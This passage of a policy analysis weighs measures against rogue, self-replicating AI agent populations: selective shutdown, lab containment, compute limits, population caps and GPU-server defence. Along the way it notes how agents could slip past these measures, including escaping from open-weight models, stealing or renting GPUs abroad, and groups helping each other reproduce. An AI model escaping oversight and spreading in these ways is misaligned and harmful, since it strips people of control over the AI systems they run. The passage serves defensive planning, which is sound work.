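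A complete halt would also have stopped a lot of legitimate work, because most of the agents that OpenAI had launched took no part in the message board. Staff who expect such a loss may hesitate to use the switch, so they would be more likely to decide quickly if they could stop one group of agents separately.

### Securing laboratories first

The few leading laboratories have the strongest models and run some of the largest groups of agents. A laboratory might prevent hundreds of agents from escaping together by fixing one flaw, and it can do this without help from machine owners around the world.

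Open-weight models are the main problem with relying on laboratory containment. A criminal could launch an agent from a downloaded model and lose control of it, and no laboratory's security could prevent this. If eight out of ten introductions came from laboratories, perfect containment would still leave two. If each unit produced 1.2 successors on average, there would be a 53% chance that at least one of those two introductions established a population.

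Supporters of containment can point out that the best closed models are ahead of open-weight ones, by six to seven months in cybersecurity according to Epoch AI's October estimate. This lead gives system owners time to fix flaws that only the strongest models can find, which is a good reason to guard closed weights. But the protection is temporary, and it helps only owners who use that time. Containment would no longer be sufficient once an open-weight model could sustain a population outside a laboratory. Nobody has shown that any model can do this yet.

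Export law now offers less support for protecting model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for certain model weights, but in May 2025 the government announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that a November 2026 rule formally removed the category.

### Restricting computing power

All agents need processors, which can't be copied like files. Supporters of hardware limits therefore see such limits as a way to control agents regardless of where the model came from.

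A capable agent may need only one GPU, and current and proposed limits apply to far larger amounts. Most of the hardware agents might steal already belongs to lawful owners, who would keep it under any of these rules. Agents that rent GPUs could move to countries with weaker checks. Rules strict enough to stop every small rental would burden a great many students, researchers and small businesses.

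Hardware limits can be useful without stopping every agent. They can prevent a population from becoming very large or from running models that need more than 100 GPUs. If countries guard new chips more carefully than old ones, the share of the world's computing power that rogue agents could reach should also fall over time. This is a convincing case that hardware limits reduce the carrying capacity, but they offer much less protection against a population establishing itself, which may take only a handful of machines.

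### Limiting the size of agent populations

Besides population pacing, Crawley and Tanaka want developers to make their measurements available for outside oversight. They present pacing as a companion to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow the growth of models' abilities.

However, nobody knows where the threshold is or whether one exists. A limit of 1,000 agents might be far below it or already above it, and a developer that set one would lose business to competitors with no limit. Adding agents in stages partly addresses the uncertainty, because the developer can measure success rates at each step instead of predicting them from a group of 16. Even if there is no threshold, a limit means that fewer agents can escape in a single incident and monitors have less activity to check.

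Limits set for each group may still not account for interactions between groups. Cadotte shows that two lineages can each shrink alone but grow together if each helps the other reproduce. Suppose each unit leaves 0.9 successors of its own type and helps the other type add 0.2. After ten generations, two groups of 100 would each fall to about 35 if kept separate, but grow to about 260 if in contact.

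Developers can also set tighter limits where escapes are more likely. In one of Cadotte's examples, agents work in two pools with different chances of producing an unauthorised copy. Applying the same limits to both pools guarantees that the expected clean-up work stays below 80 units, while using separate figures for each lowers that bound to 20. But this requires measuring the chance of escape in each pool, and no such measurements exist for real agents.

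### Strengthening general cyberdefence

Better security on ordinary machines lowers the chance that a rogue agent's attempt to spread succeeds, reduces the number of available hosts and raises the rate at which agents lose the hosts they have. It works against self-hosted agents from any laboratory or open-weight model. It also protects owners from human intruders, so the money is not wasted if rogue agents never appear.

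Computer owners have been slow to remove the Conficker worm and cancel leaked passwords. Better models could also find new flaws faster than people fix old ones. If each agent left five successors and lasted 14 days on average, owners would have to cut that lifetime to less than three days to make the population shrink. That would mean finding half of all agents within two days instead of ten.

Defenders can limit self-hosted agents without securing the whole internet. Thirteen million GPUs would fill about 1.6 million servers with eight each, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Monitoring those servers for unexplained GPU use is a much smaller job than cleaning every infected computer, although it would miss consumer graphics cards. Owners would have to accept some false alarms, and customers who rent servers might object to closer monitoring.

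For self-hosted agents, protecting GPU servers and finding intruders on them quickly looks like the most useful measure after laboratory containment. It can prevent a population from establishing itself as well as reduce its final size, and it doesn't require anyone to know the critical population size. It would not stop agents that depend on a model provider. For those, the provider's ability to recognise and close their accounts matters more.
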